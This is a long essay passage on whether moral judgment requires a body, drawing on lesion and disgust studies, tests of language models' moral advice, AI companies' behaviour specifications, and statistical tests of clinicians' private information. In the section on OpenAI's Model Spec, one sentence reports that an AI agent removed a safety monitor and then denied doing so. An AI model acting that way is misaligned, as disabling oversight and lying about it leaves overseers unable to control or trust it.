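In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region that Damasio's patient EVR had lost. In one dilemma, enemy soldiers will find and kill a group of people in hiding unless someone smothers a crying baby. Compared with healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the brain, the patients were more willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several. They judged much like the other groups when the harm was less direct, or when nearly everyone agrees it would be wrong.

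The patients had evidently kept most of their moral knowledge. Their unusual answers weren't clearly mistaken, since many philosophers would defend them. The experiment shows that this part of the brain affects how people choose between avoiding a terrible act and saving more lives, but it doesn't show which choice is better.

A second experiment, by Young and colleagues in 2010, found something closer to an error. They asked patients with similar damage about failed attempts to harm, such as a woman putting sugar in a friend's coffee because she believes it is poison. The patients judged such attempts more acceptable than other people did. They could understand what the woman meant to do, but her intention seemed to matter less to them when nobody got hurt.

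The damaged region helps produce feelings, but it also helps people compare options and imagine things that have not happened. Evidence from these patients therefore doesn't establish that people need feelings to recognise how much an intention matters. The patients also still have some emotions. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and neither gets any if the other refuses. Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that patients with this damage refused unfair offers more often than other people, which looks more like anger than indifference.

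Damage to the prefrontal cortex may do more harm in infancy than in adulthood. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had injured it before they were 16 months old. Both lied and stole, showed little remorse, and reasoned poorly about moral questions, whereas people injured as adults can usually still explain what is right. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that people may need normal emotional reactions more for learning about morality than for using what they have already learned. A language model learns differently, from the words of people who mostly had those reactions, so the finding does not show whether it needs them too.

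Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include shallow emotions and a lack of remorse. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 109 prison inmates which acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. Inmates with higher overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the others, although shallow emotion by itself was associated with somewhat worse results. Knowing that an act is wrong seems to require less feeling than being motivated not to do it.

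### Bitter drinks and bad smells

Other psychologists induced a feeling to see whether it changed people's moral judgments. In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a flash of disgust whenever they read a certain ordinary word. The participants judged some misdeeds more harshly when the description contained the word. A few even found fault with a student who tried to choose interesting topics for discussion. In 2008 Simone Schnall and colleagues reported that a bad smell or a dirty desk could also make people's moral judgments more severe.

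These results suggested that people rely partly on feelings of disgust to judge right and wrong, but later research has given the effect little support. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the available experiments in 2015 and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. In a 2011 experiment with 57 participants, Kendall Eskine and colleagues found that people who had just drunk something bitter made harsher moral judgments. Eric Ghelfi and colleagues found no such effect across 11 later studies that repeated the experiment with a total of 1,137 people.

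So disgust from an unrelated source has little or no effect on moral judgment. But the experiments with smells and drinks did not test whether a feeling caused by the case itself can help someone judge it. A nurse who feels uneasy about how a relative talks to a patient, for example, is reacting to the case, and her unease may direct her attention to something that matters.

### An advice column and a chatbot

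Language models have no body, but many readers like their moral advice. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans who compared the two sets of advice rated the model's as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. In an earlier experiment, Aharoni and colleagues found that 299 American adults preferred GPT-4's explanations of why acts were right or wrong to those written by people.

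These ratings show that a model can write moral advice that ordinary readers find sensible, which few people expected from a machine without a body or a childhood. They can't show that the advice is right. Readers may reward a warm tone, a tidy structure or an answer that avoids offending anyone, and they never learn how each piece of advice would have turned out for the letter writer. A columnist may also write to interest thousands of readers, while the model just answers the question.

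More importantly, the letter writer had already done much of the discerning by noticing a moral problem and choosing which facts seemed relevant. In McDowell's example, the hard part is noticing, while getting ready for a party, that the friend needs comfort. Someone who writes to a newspaper asking whether to skip a party for an unhappy friend has already noticed this.

### Moral details and surface wording

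A good adviser's recommendation should change when a morally important detail changes, but not when only the wording does. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested this by asking language models and people about realistic dilemmas, with the question worded in opposite ways. "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" call for opposite answers. Most of the models leaned toward answering "no" to both, so their advice depended on the wording, a bias the people did not have. The models also had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting.

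The researchers traced both tendencies to the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, because versions without that training did not show them in the same way. A missing body is therefore an unlikely explanation. In another study from 2025, Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg found that a morally irrelevant change of labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", could reverse models' choices between two options.

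Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2026 that researchers need to find out whether a model reaches its moral answers for relevant reasons, not only whether the answers are acceptable. They proposed using unusual cases that resemble familiar ones, because these are less likely to have appeared in the model's training data. For example, a man might donate sperm so that his infertile son and the son's wife can have a child. This raises questions about family relationships, but it is not incest, and a model that condemned it as incest would probably be reacting to words that often occur together.

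The labelling and wording experiments used models that companies have since replaced, so newer ones may be steadier. Some weaknesses may be harder to remove. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) describe wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis can't solve. Some strategies, such as rules of thumb, deal with the problem directly. Others help a person decide which strategy suits the case, and include recognising the limits of one's knowledge, taking other people's perspectives and adapting to the context. They argue that AI systems have particular trouble with the second kind. This fits the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected with Humanity's First Exam, in which most models seldom expressed doubt. But none of the strategies they list obviously requires a feeling body, and Johnson, Karimi and colleagues wrote the article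 partly to suggest how engineers could build wiser machines.

### Lying in the grass with a teacher

The psychologist M. J. Crockett (2026), in *What AI Can't Know*, argues from Buddhist ethics that moral wisdom is embodied and grows in relationships between people, so nobody can program compassion. Some Buddhist teachers are already having companies build digital copies of them to keep teaching after they die. A chatbot cannot be physically present with someone, as Crockett was when lying under aspen trees with the Zen teacher Joan Halifax a few days before Halifax had heart surgery. Crockett later worried about having been too distracted on what might have been their last day together.

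This is a good description of what a student would lose with a digital teacher. Both of them knew Halifax could die, which gave the afternoon a meaning that no conversation with a stored program could have. Crockett also thinks a Buddhist AI appeals to people partly because they mistakenly hope for a source of perfect answers, whereas the Buddhist teachings Crockett learned encourage them to stop grasping for such answers.

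But the quality of a machine's judgment is a separate question from the value of the relationship. A letter from a stranger can contain wiser advice than a beloved teacher gives. If compassion means sharing in someone's suffering, a program that feels nothing cannot have it. If it means noticing suffering and finding a response that helps, researchers can test how often a program does this. GPT-4o scored better on a safety test when prompted to reflect on Buddhist principles, including boundless care. This suggests that such principles can affect what a model does even if it feels no care.

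### What the Vatican claims

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, makes a broader case. Following Thomas Aquinas, it distinguishes *ratio*, or step-by-step reasoning, from *intellectus*, the intuitive grasp of truth that gives reasoning its starting point. Its examples of human intelligence include an artisan who discerns in raw material a form that others do not see, and a friend who knows the right word to say. It treats body and soul as a single nature, so a person normally knows things only with the help of a body.

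Some of the Vatican's claims are about what computers can do. It holds that computers remain confined to a logical and mathematical framework and learn from recorded data, whereas people grow up through sensations, emotions and relationships. It says people can gain wisdom from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, and that no device that works only with data can match this. The Vatican also writes that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", and the word "currently" leaves open the possibility that later systems could. The point about data is weaker than it sounds, because the data include what many people wrote about their illnesses and reconciliations. A model could learn something about illness from a million patients' accounts, though it would not learn what it is like to be ill in the way a patient does.

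The claim that machines cannot have empathy is harder to test. The Vatican describes an emotion as a way a whole person relates to the world and to their own life, with the body playing a central part. On this view, a program that always found the right words for a grieving widow would still only be simulating empathy. Smith's distinction between reckoning and judgment similarly implies that even perfect performance would not be enough.

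*Antiqua et Nova* also teaches that only a human being is a moral agent, who decides freely, follows a conscience and accepts the consequences. It says that people who use a machine to make decisions remain responsible for the power they have handed over, and that everyone involved at each stage should be accountable for their part. Pope Leo XIV continued this concern with the human person in his May 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, on protecting humanity in the age of AI.

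The claims about responsibility do not depend on those about ability. Suppose a program advised families about ending life support, and its advice was better than experienced doctors' by every possible measure. A hospital could still have good reason to require a doctor to make the decision with the family, because the family can question the doctor, and the doctor can apologise or lose a licence. Conversely, a program's advice is not bad just because nobody can punish the program. Requiring a human signature also achieves little if the doctor signs whatever the program recommends, and the Vatican itself warns against depending too much on AI for decisions.

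### Where instructions run out

Philosophers and religious leaders are still debating whether machines can have moral judgment, but the companies that make them have begun to rely on it. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules. It hopes Claude will be sensitive to many considerations at once and weigh them quickly and sensibly, which is close to what McDowell meant by virtue.

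Anthropic gives a practical reason for this preference. If Claude were trained to always recommend professional help when someone raised an emotional subject, even when this did the person no good, it might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping people in other situations too. But Anthropic also sees advantages in rules, which are predictable and make it harder for users to talk a model into something harmful. It therefore keeps a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to make biological weapons. It also asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight, because imperfect training could have given the model mistaken values without anyone noticing.

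OpenAI gives a similar reason for the October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions do not address, while staying faithful to what people intend and to human oversight. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new version drops most of its rules about style. The new version keeps many other rules as defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits where people need protection.

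The Spec warns models against following instructions only literally, which will fail in cases nobody foresaw, and against privately deciding what people "really" want, which takes the decision away from them. For example, a user who asks for help with an angry email might regret sending it. The model may point this out and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. The model then does some of the work of discernment, such as noticing that the email may be a mistake, while a person keeps the choice and the responsibility.

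None of this shows that the models have the judgment their makers hope for. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. As Constantin notes, the company had disclosed only a week earlier that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

Examples may be the hardest part of such documents to get right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the new examples several considerations all support the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do when its values conflict. He also regrets that OpenAI cut passages about kindness and loving humanity as if they were matters of style. He thinks the Spec is still mainly a set of principles and rules for action, whereas Anthropic emphasizes character. McDowell's pupil learns to judge from a few cases and some talk about why they matter. A pupil taught only easy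 cases could get them all right and still not know what to do when a friend needs comfort and someone else has a right to the same evening.

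## How could a test tell embodied discernment from computation?

Moral judgment is hard to test because people rarely find out who was right. Hospitals are a better place to compare people with machines because it usually becomes clear within a few weeks which patients were in danger. But counting the mistakes a nurse and a program make about the same patients could still mislead. The nurse might make fewer mistakes only because the program was badly designed, or might make more and still notice something that no program could work out from the data it receives.

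### A worse forecaster who knows more

Suppose an outcome is the sum of two quantities, X and U. X is either 3 or −3, U is either 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. An algorithm receives only X. Its best forecast is X, because U is as likely to add 1 as to subtract 1. An expert perceives both quantities but counts each only as +1 or −1, so the expert's forecast is sign(X) + sign(U).

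| X | U | Outcome | Algorithm's forecast | Expert's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| −3 | 1 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| −3 | −1 | −4 | −3 | −2 |

The algorithm is always wrong by 1, so its mean squared error is 1. The expert is always wrong by 2, which gives a mean squared error of 4. Anyone who compared only their accuracy would dismiss the expert. But subtracting sign(X) from the expert's forecast leaves exactly U, so

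X + (expert's forecast − sign(X)) = X + U

and the two together make no error at all.

Another forecaster might ignore U and forecast sign(X). That person's mean squared error would be 5, only a little worse than the expert's, but the forecasts would add nothing to the algorithm's. Accuracy hardly distinguishes this person from the expert, although only the expert has private information.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) uses a fuller version of this example to introduce a test for private information. The test works even if nobody has recorded U or knows what it is.

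### Swapping the doctors' answers

Suppose two patients have identical records, and a doctor admits one to hospital and sends the other home. If the doctor knows only what is in the records, which patient is admitted is a matter of chance, and swapping the two decisions is as likely to help as to harm. If such swaps usually cause mistakes, the doctor must be responding to some difference that the records leave out.

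The test has four steps:

1. Find pairs of cases with the same recorded data, or very nearly the same.
2. Toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to exchange the expert's two answers, and then count the mistakes across all the pairs.
3. Repeat this many times with new coin tosses.
4. Calculate how often the shuffled answers did at least as well as the real ones. This share is the p-value, which estimates how often an expert without private information would do this well by luck.

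Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments at three American hospitals with stomach or bowel bleeding. Hospitals often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for findings such as low blood pressure, abnormal blood tests and fainting. The researchers counted a case as serious if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

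| Who decides | Patients admitted | Serious cases admitted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 99% | 55% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 60% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 66% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 79% |

The doctors were cautious and admitted many people who turned out not to need admission. Admitting everyone with a score above 1, a threshold that guidelines accept, would have caught nearly as many serious cases with fewer unnecessary admissions. So the score was at least as accurate as the doctors.

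The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine items that the score uses. In 956 pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions didn't change the number of mistakes, usually because the doctors made the same decision about both patients or both patients had the same outcome. Swapping added mistakes in 42 pairs and removed them in two. If the doctors had no private information, each of those 44 pairs would be like a coin toss, and the chance of at least 42 going in the doctors' favour would be about 1 in 18 billion. The published p-value is "below 0.001" because 1,000 rounds of shuffling can't establish a smaller value.

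### What did the doctors know?

It may have been something ordinary, such as whether the patient was taking blood-thinning drugs. These make severe bleeding more likely, but the score doesn't include them, and a patient's medical record may not mention them. A doctor can find out by asking. That would be private information, but it is neither tacit nor bodily. The doctors may also have noticed a patient's colour or manner, but the test can't distinguish this from an answer to a simple question.

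Some patients also looked more alike in the data than they were, because the score converts blood results into a few broad levels. Two "identical" patients could have noticeably different results, which the doctors could see. Alur and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the original measurements. No two patients now matched exactly, but among the 1,000 closest pairs, exchanging the decisions still did harm in 36 and helped in six.

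Two features of the study may have made the doctors look more accurate than they were. First, admitted patients are more likely to receive urgent treatment, which counts as proof that they needed admission. A different specialist usually decided on that treatment, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. Second, if a patient went home and later needed care at a hospital outside the group, the data would show a correct discharge.

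The test can detect private information that isn't there if the paired cases are too different. When Alur and colleagues forced all 500 cases in one simulation into pairs, the test detected private information every time in an expert who had none. The test can also miss private information when there are few cases. In a simulation with 200 cases, it became reliable only when the expert was correct about three-quarters of the time on cases that the data could not separate.

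Even a clear positive result is not evidence that doctors do something a computer can't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) point out in a follow-up study, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, that no function can distinguish patients whose data are identical. A function gives one answer for each input, whether or not it is computable. The doctors did better because they had information beyond the nine items, without which even a mind with unlimited insight couldn't have told the two patients apart.

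For the same reason, the test would miss uncomputable insight if it existed. A doctor who applied such insight to the nine items alone would reach the same conclusion about two patients with identical items, so exchanging the answers would change nothing.

### Patients who look alike to a machine

Identical cases are very rare when the data are detailed. The follow-up study therefore grouped emergency patients whom decision trees with at most three checks in a row couldn't usefully distinguish, even if the patients' data differed. A check might be whether the patient's blood pressure is below a certain level. This produced seven groups, and within some of them the doctors' decisions still helped predict who was in danger.

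Over all patients, though, adding the doctors' decisions only reduced the mean squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors' extra information seemed to help mainly with some patients. One policy used the doctors' decisions in only one of the seven groups and automated the other 86% of decisions. It admitted 97.4% of the serious cases and 53.6% of the others, whereas the doctors admitted 77.0% of the others. Guidelines require a rule to catch at least 99% of serious cases, so a hospital couldn't adopt this policy as it stands.

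In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) used the same method on a task where the experts had no extra information about the patient. Three radiologists and eight algorithms checked the same 500 chest X-rays for a partly or fully collapsed lung, and did about equally well overall. All eight algorithms answered "collapsed" for 148 of the X-rays, and the published percentages imply that they were right about 106 and wrong about 42. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 patients without a collapsed lung, but also wrongly cleared 17 of the 106 who had one.

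This radiologist had seen something in the pictures that the algorithms' answers did not reflect. About half of the patients the radiologist cleared were healthy, compared with 28% of the whole group. But following the radiologist every time would have corrected 18 mistakes and introduced 17 new ones.

This is closer to a test of judgment than the emergency-room study, because people and machines saw the same images. But a different algorithm might have found what the radiologist found, and the same algorithms might have cleared some of these patients with a stricter threshold. The researchers also treated the majority opinion of five other radiologists as correct, so any mistaken habit that radiologists share would have counted in the radiologist's favour. Alur and colleagues leave open whether experts in general contribute extra information or apply a rule that the algorithms in question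 cannot express, though such a rule could still be computable.

They also analysed an experiment in which volunteers looked at photographs of teams that had tried an escape room puzzle and guessed which teams had succeeded. A program that received 33 facts about each photograph, such as the number of people in it, was right 72.2% of the time. The volunteers were in four groups with different amounts of training, and the most accurate group was right 67.3% of the time. But the guesses of all four groups helped to separate successes from failures among photographs that the program rated alike. The volunteers could see the whole photograph, so they may have used details that were not among the 33 facts.

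### Why a team can fail to use what a person knows

It might seem simpler to let the person and the machine work together and see whether they beat the machine. But the result also depends on how they settle disagreements. If they always keep an answer they agree on, the pair will be more accurate than the machine alone only if

corrections > spoiled answers

where a correction is a case in which the machine was wrong and the person rightly overruled it, and a spoiled answer is one in which the machine was right and the person wrongly overruled it. For the radiologist with the 148 X-rays, this would have been 18 against 17.

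*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives conditions of this kind and applies them to seven clinical case studies. It reports a "dominance trap", in which a machine's large advantage in accuracy can make people less likely to correct it when it is wrong. A nurse who knows something useful may keep quiet because the program is usually right. If the pair then does no better than the program, this is weak evidence that she had nothing to add.

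*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that someone who perfectly combined their own knowledge with a machine's advice would never do worse for receiving the advice, but would gain less from it the more it overlapped with what they already knew. When people do worse with advice, it is because of how they use it. A test for private information should therefore record the person's judgment before showing them the machine's answer, and use a statistical method to combine the two.

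### Reading worry from a chart

Hospital nurses may notice changes that the vital signs do not yet show, such as growing paleness, slight confusion, or blood pressure that takes longer to recover after they turn the patient over. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed what triggers nurses' worry about a patient, hoping to help nurses put their intuition into words. Another approach is to find traces of this worry in what nurses do.

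With paper charts, a worried nurse could put a coloured sheet at the front or circle a number in red. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* explains that electronic records have no signal as visible as these, and that other staff rarely look at nurses' comments. Its authors developed a program called CONCERN, which infers nurses' worry largely from when and how often they make entries in the record.

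*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives two examples of what the program looks for. A nurse may check a patient's vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy requires it only every six. Or she may hold back a scheduled dose of metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is about 60 when it is usually about 90. Every hour, the program uses the previous day's entries to give the patient a green, yellow or red mark, which everyone on the medical team can see.

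*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025) reports a trial that ran for a year at each of two American health systems. The researchers randomly assigned 37 hospital units to use the program and 37 to continue as usual, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. In the survival analysis, 181 patients died in units with the program and 265 in the others. Adjusted for differences such as age and other illnesses, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with the program (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%).

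Deaths were rare in both groups. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises research for doctors, gives the rates as 0.55% with the program and 0.95% without it, or about one fewer death for every 250 patients. Patients in units with the program also had shorter hospital stays, about 6.6 days compared with 7.2. They were 24.9% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care, perhaps because doctors acted on the warnings earlier.

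These transfers make the difference in deaths harder to interpret. The researchers followed each patient only until the first serious event, so they did not count deaths in intensive care after an unplanned transfer. Based on the adjusted risks, the units with the program had roughly 100 fewer deaths and 100 more unplanned transfers than expected. Uncounted deaths could explain some of the difference, but they could explain all of it only if nearly all of those extra patients died, which is unlikely.

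The trial is good evidence that hospitals can use nurses' worry to help patients, and that a computer can detect that worry without anyone putting it into words. But the program never examines the patient and, in effect, relies on nurses to do so. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says the program would not work without the nurses' decisions and expert opinions.

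### Adding the vital signs

The trial compared the program with usual care, and did not test whether nurses' worry adds anything to the vital signs. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* that staff training and the design of the display may also have helped. They studied prediction separately, using the records of 63,285 intensive-care patients from 208 American hospitals. Of these patients, 3,420 died or had a cardiac arrest.

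They tried to predict these events at least 12 hours ahead from a standard score based on vital signs, from how often nurses recorded observations, and from both together. They judged each method by its F-measure, which combines the share of endangered patients that the method catches (recall) with the share of its alarms that are right (precision):

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

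| Information used | Endangered patients caught | Correct alarms | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 24% | 12% | 0.16 |
| Nurses' recording | 23% | 19% | 0.19 |
| Both | 28% | 26% | 0.25 |

The figures are averages over 100 runs, so they don't fit the formula exactly. Combining the two kinds of information worked best, though it still missed nearly three-quarters of the endangered patients.

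The comparison with vital signs is somewhat unfair, because Wan and colleagues trained the other two models on the data but used the standard score as it was, with a fixed threshold. This training may explain part of the combined model's advantage over the score. The combined model's advantage over the model based on the nurses' recording is easier to interpret, because both were trained in the same way. This advantage shows that vital signs add information to the nurses' behaviour. To show that the nurses' behaviour adds information to vital signs, researchers would need to compare the combined model with one trained on vital signs alone.

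Frequent recording is also an imperfect sign of intuition. Patients who later died or had a cardiac arrest averaged about 37 heart-rate entries, compared with 25 for the others. Some nurses may have checked more often because they had a bad feeling, but others may have because a doctor told them to or because the patient was obviously very ill.

### Giving the machine the same sights and sounds

In the emergency-room study, the doctor could observe the patient directly, while the score used only nine items. A stricter test would give a machine everything the person on the scene could perceive. For example, a hospital could record patients with cameras and microphones, measure the warmth and dampness of their skin, and include what they told the nurse. Researchers could then train a neural network on this data and check whether adding the nurse's judgment improved its predictions.

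If private information is the whole explanation, recording it should make the swap test's positive results fall to about the chance rate. Alur and colleagues showed this in a simulation with an artificial expert who responded to an unrecorded variable, U. The test detected the expert's use of U in 94 of 100 runs. When they included U in the recorded data, the test gave a positive result in only three of 100 runs.

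No two recordings of patients would be identical, so researchers would have to compare patients whom the network rates alike. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) describes another method, which is to add the person's decisions to the machine's data and see whether the best achievable result improves.

If the nurse still added something, the recordings might lack a cue, such as a smell, or the network might not have learned to use a cue they contain. To find out which, the researchers could ask other experienced nurses to judge the patients from the recordings alone. If these nurses did as well as the nurse at the bedside, the recordings must contain enough information, and the network is failing to use it. If they did no better than the network, the recordings probably lack a cue, although the nurses may just need practice at judging patients on a screen.

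### Quieting the body

A test that equalized information would still not show whether the nurse's body helps her use it. Studies suggest that people with spinal injuries or failing autonomic nerves can choose well despite weaker bodily signals, but those studies used a card game. Researchers could instead have experienced nurses judge recordings of patients twice, once after taking a drug that damps the heart's response to stress and once after taking a placebo. The nurses should not know which they had taken, and the drug should act mainly outside the brain, because it might otherwise dull their thinking directly.

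If their judgments got worse, that would be evidence that the bodily signal helps. No change would be weaker evidence against this, because the drug would leave other signals intact, such as those from the gut and muscles.

Researchers could also record the nurse's pulse and sweating at the bedside, along with her stated opinion, and check whether adding the bodily readings to her opinion improves predictions about the patient. If it did, her body would be picking up something she did not report. But a program could use those readings too, as CONCERN uses the timing of nurses' entries.

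To find out whether a body matters for *learning*, researchers could compare a machine that learned to interpret touch by handling objects with one that learned from recordings of the same contacts. Both would then be given the same new readings. If the first machine judged them better, acting in the world would have taught it something that the recordings did not teach the other. The two would need equal amounts of practice, or the results would mostly reflect which machine had practised more.

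### Situations new to both

Some people who think discernment requires a living body expect machines to do well on familiar problems and fail when circumstances change. Most existing tests can't check this prediction. Alur and colleagues, for example, note that their methods assume the kinds of cases stay the same over time.

Newborns would make a good test. Some of their signs of infection are the opposite of an adult's, so experience on an adult ward can mislead. Researchers could show recordings of newborns to nurses who had worked only with adults and to a network trained only on adults. They would reveal the outcome after each case and count the mistakes each made over the first 20, 50 and 100 babies. The theory predicts that the nurses would notice sooner that their old cues no longer worked.

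Such a test is fair only if the situation is equally new to the person and the machine. A nurse may have children of her own, and a language model has probably processed textbooks on newborn care. The researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as success. Otherwise either side could explain away a bad result by saying the situation was not really new or the machine needed more data.

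### Why no record can prove that a judgment is uncomputable

Suppose machines failed all these tests, and the nurse kept judging better than every program that had the same recordings and adapted faster to new patients. That would be remarkable, but it wouldn't prove that her judgment was uncomputable.

If a person judges whether each of 1,000 babies needs a doctor, a very simple program can reproduce the entire record by storing a list: baby 1, yes; baby 2, no; and so on. There are 2 to the power of 1,000 possible records, and such a program exists for every one of them. It works even if two babies with identical data got different answers, because the program can look up each baby by its number in the list. Some algorithm therefore fits any finite record of behaviour, however the person produced it.

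Such a list is useless for judging baby 1,001, and nobody thinks that a nurse works this way. But once she has judged that baby, a list of 1,001 answers fits her record. However many babies she judges, some list will fit, because only an infinite collection of questions can be uncomputable. Turing's question of whether a program will eventually stop is uncomputable only when it covers *every* program and input. For any thousand of these cases, a computer could store a list of the right answers, even if nobody knew which list was correct.

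A finite record also cannot prove that the machine and the nurse will always judge alike. The machine may agree with the nurse about 1,000 babies and disagree about the next, as Wittgenstein's pupil departed from the teacher's series after 1,000.

A list of cases cannot prove that a judgment is uncomputable. A proof might start from an exact definition of the task, as Turing's did, or from a well-tested physical theory in which living brains do something that no computer can reproduce. Nobody has such a definition or theory for recognising a sick baby.

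Experiments can still reveal practical limits. With 300 yes-or-no cues, a baby could present about 2 × 10^90 combinations, too many for any computer to list. A useful program must therefore learn from a small fraction of them and generalise to the rest. Researchers can measure how many examples it needs, how large it has to be, and whether it still makes mistakes that a nurse with the same information would avoid.
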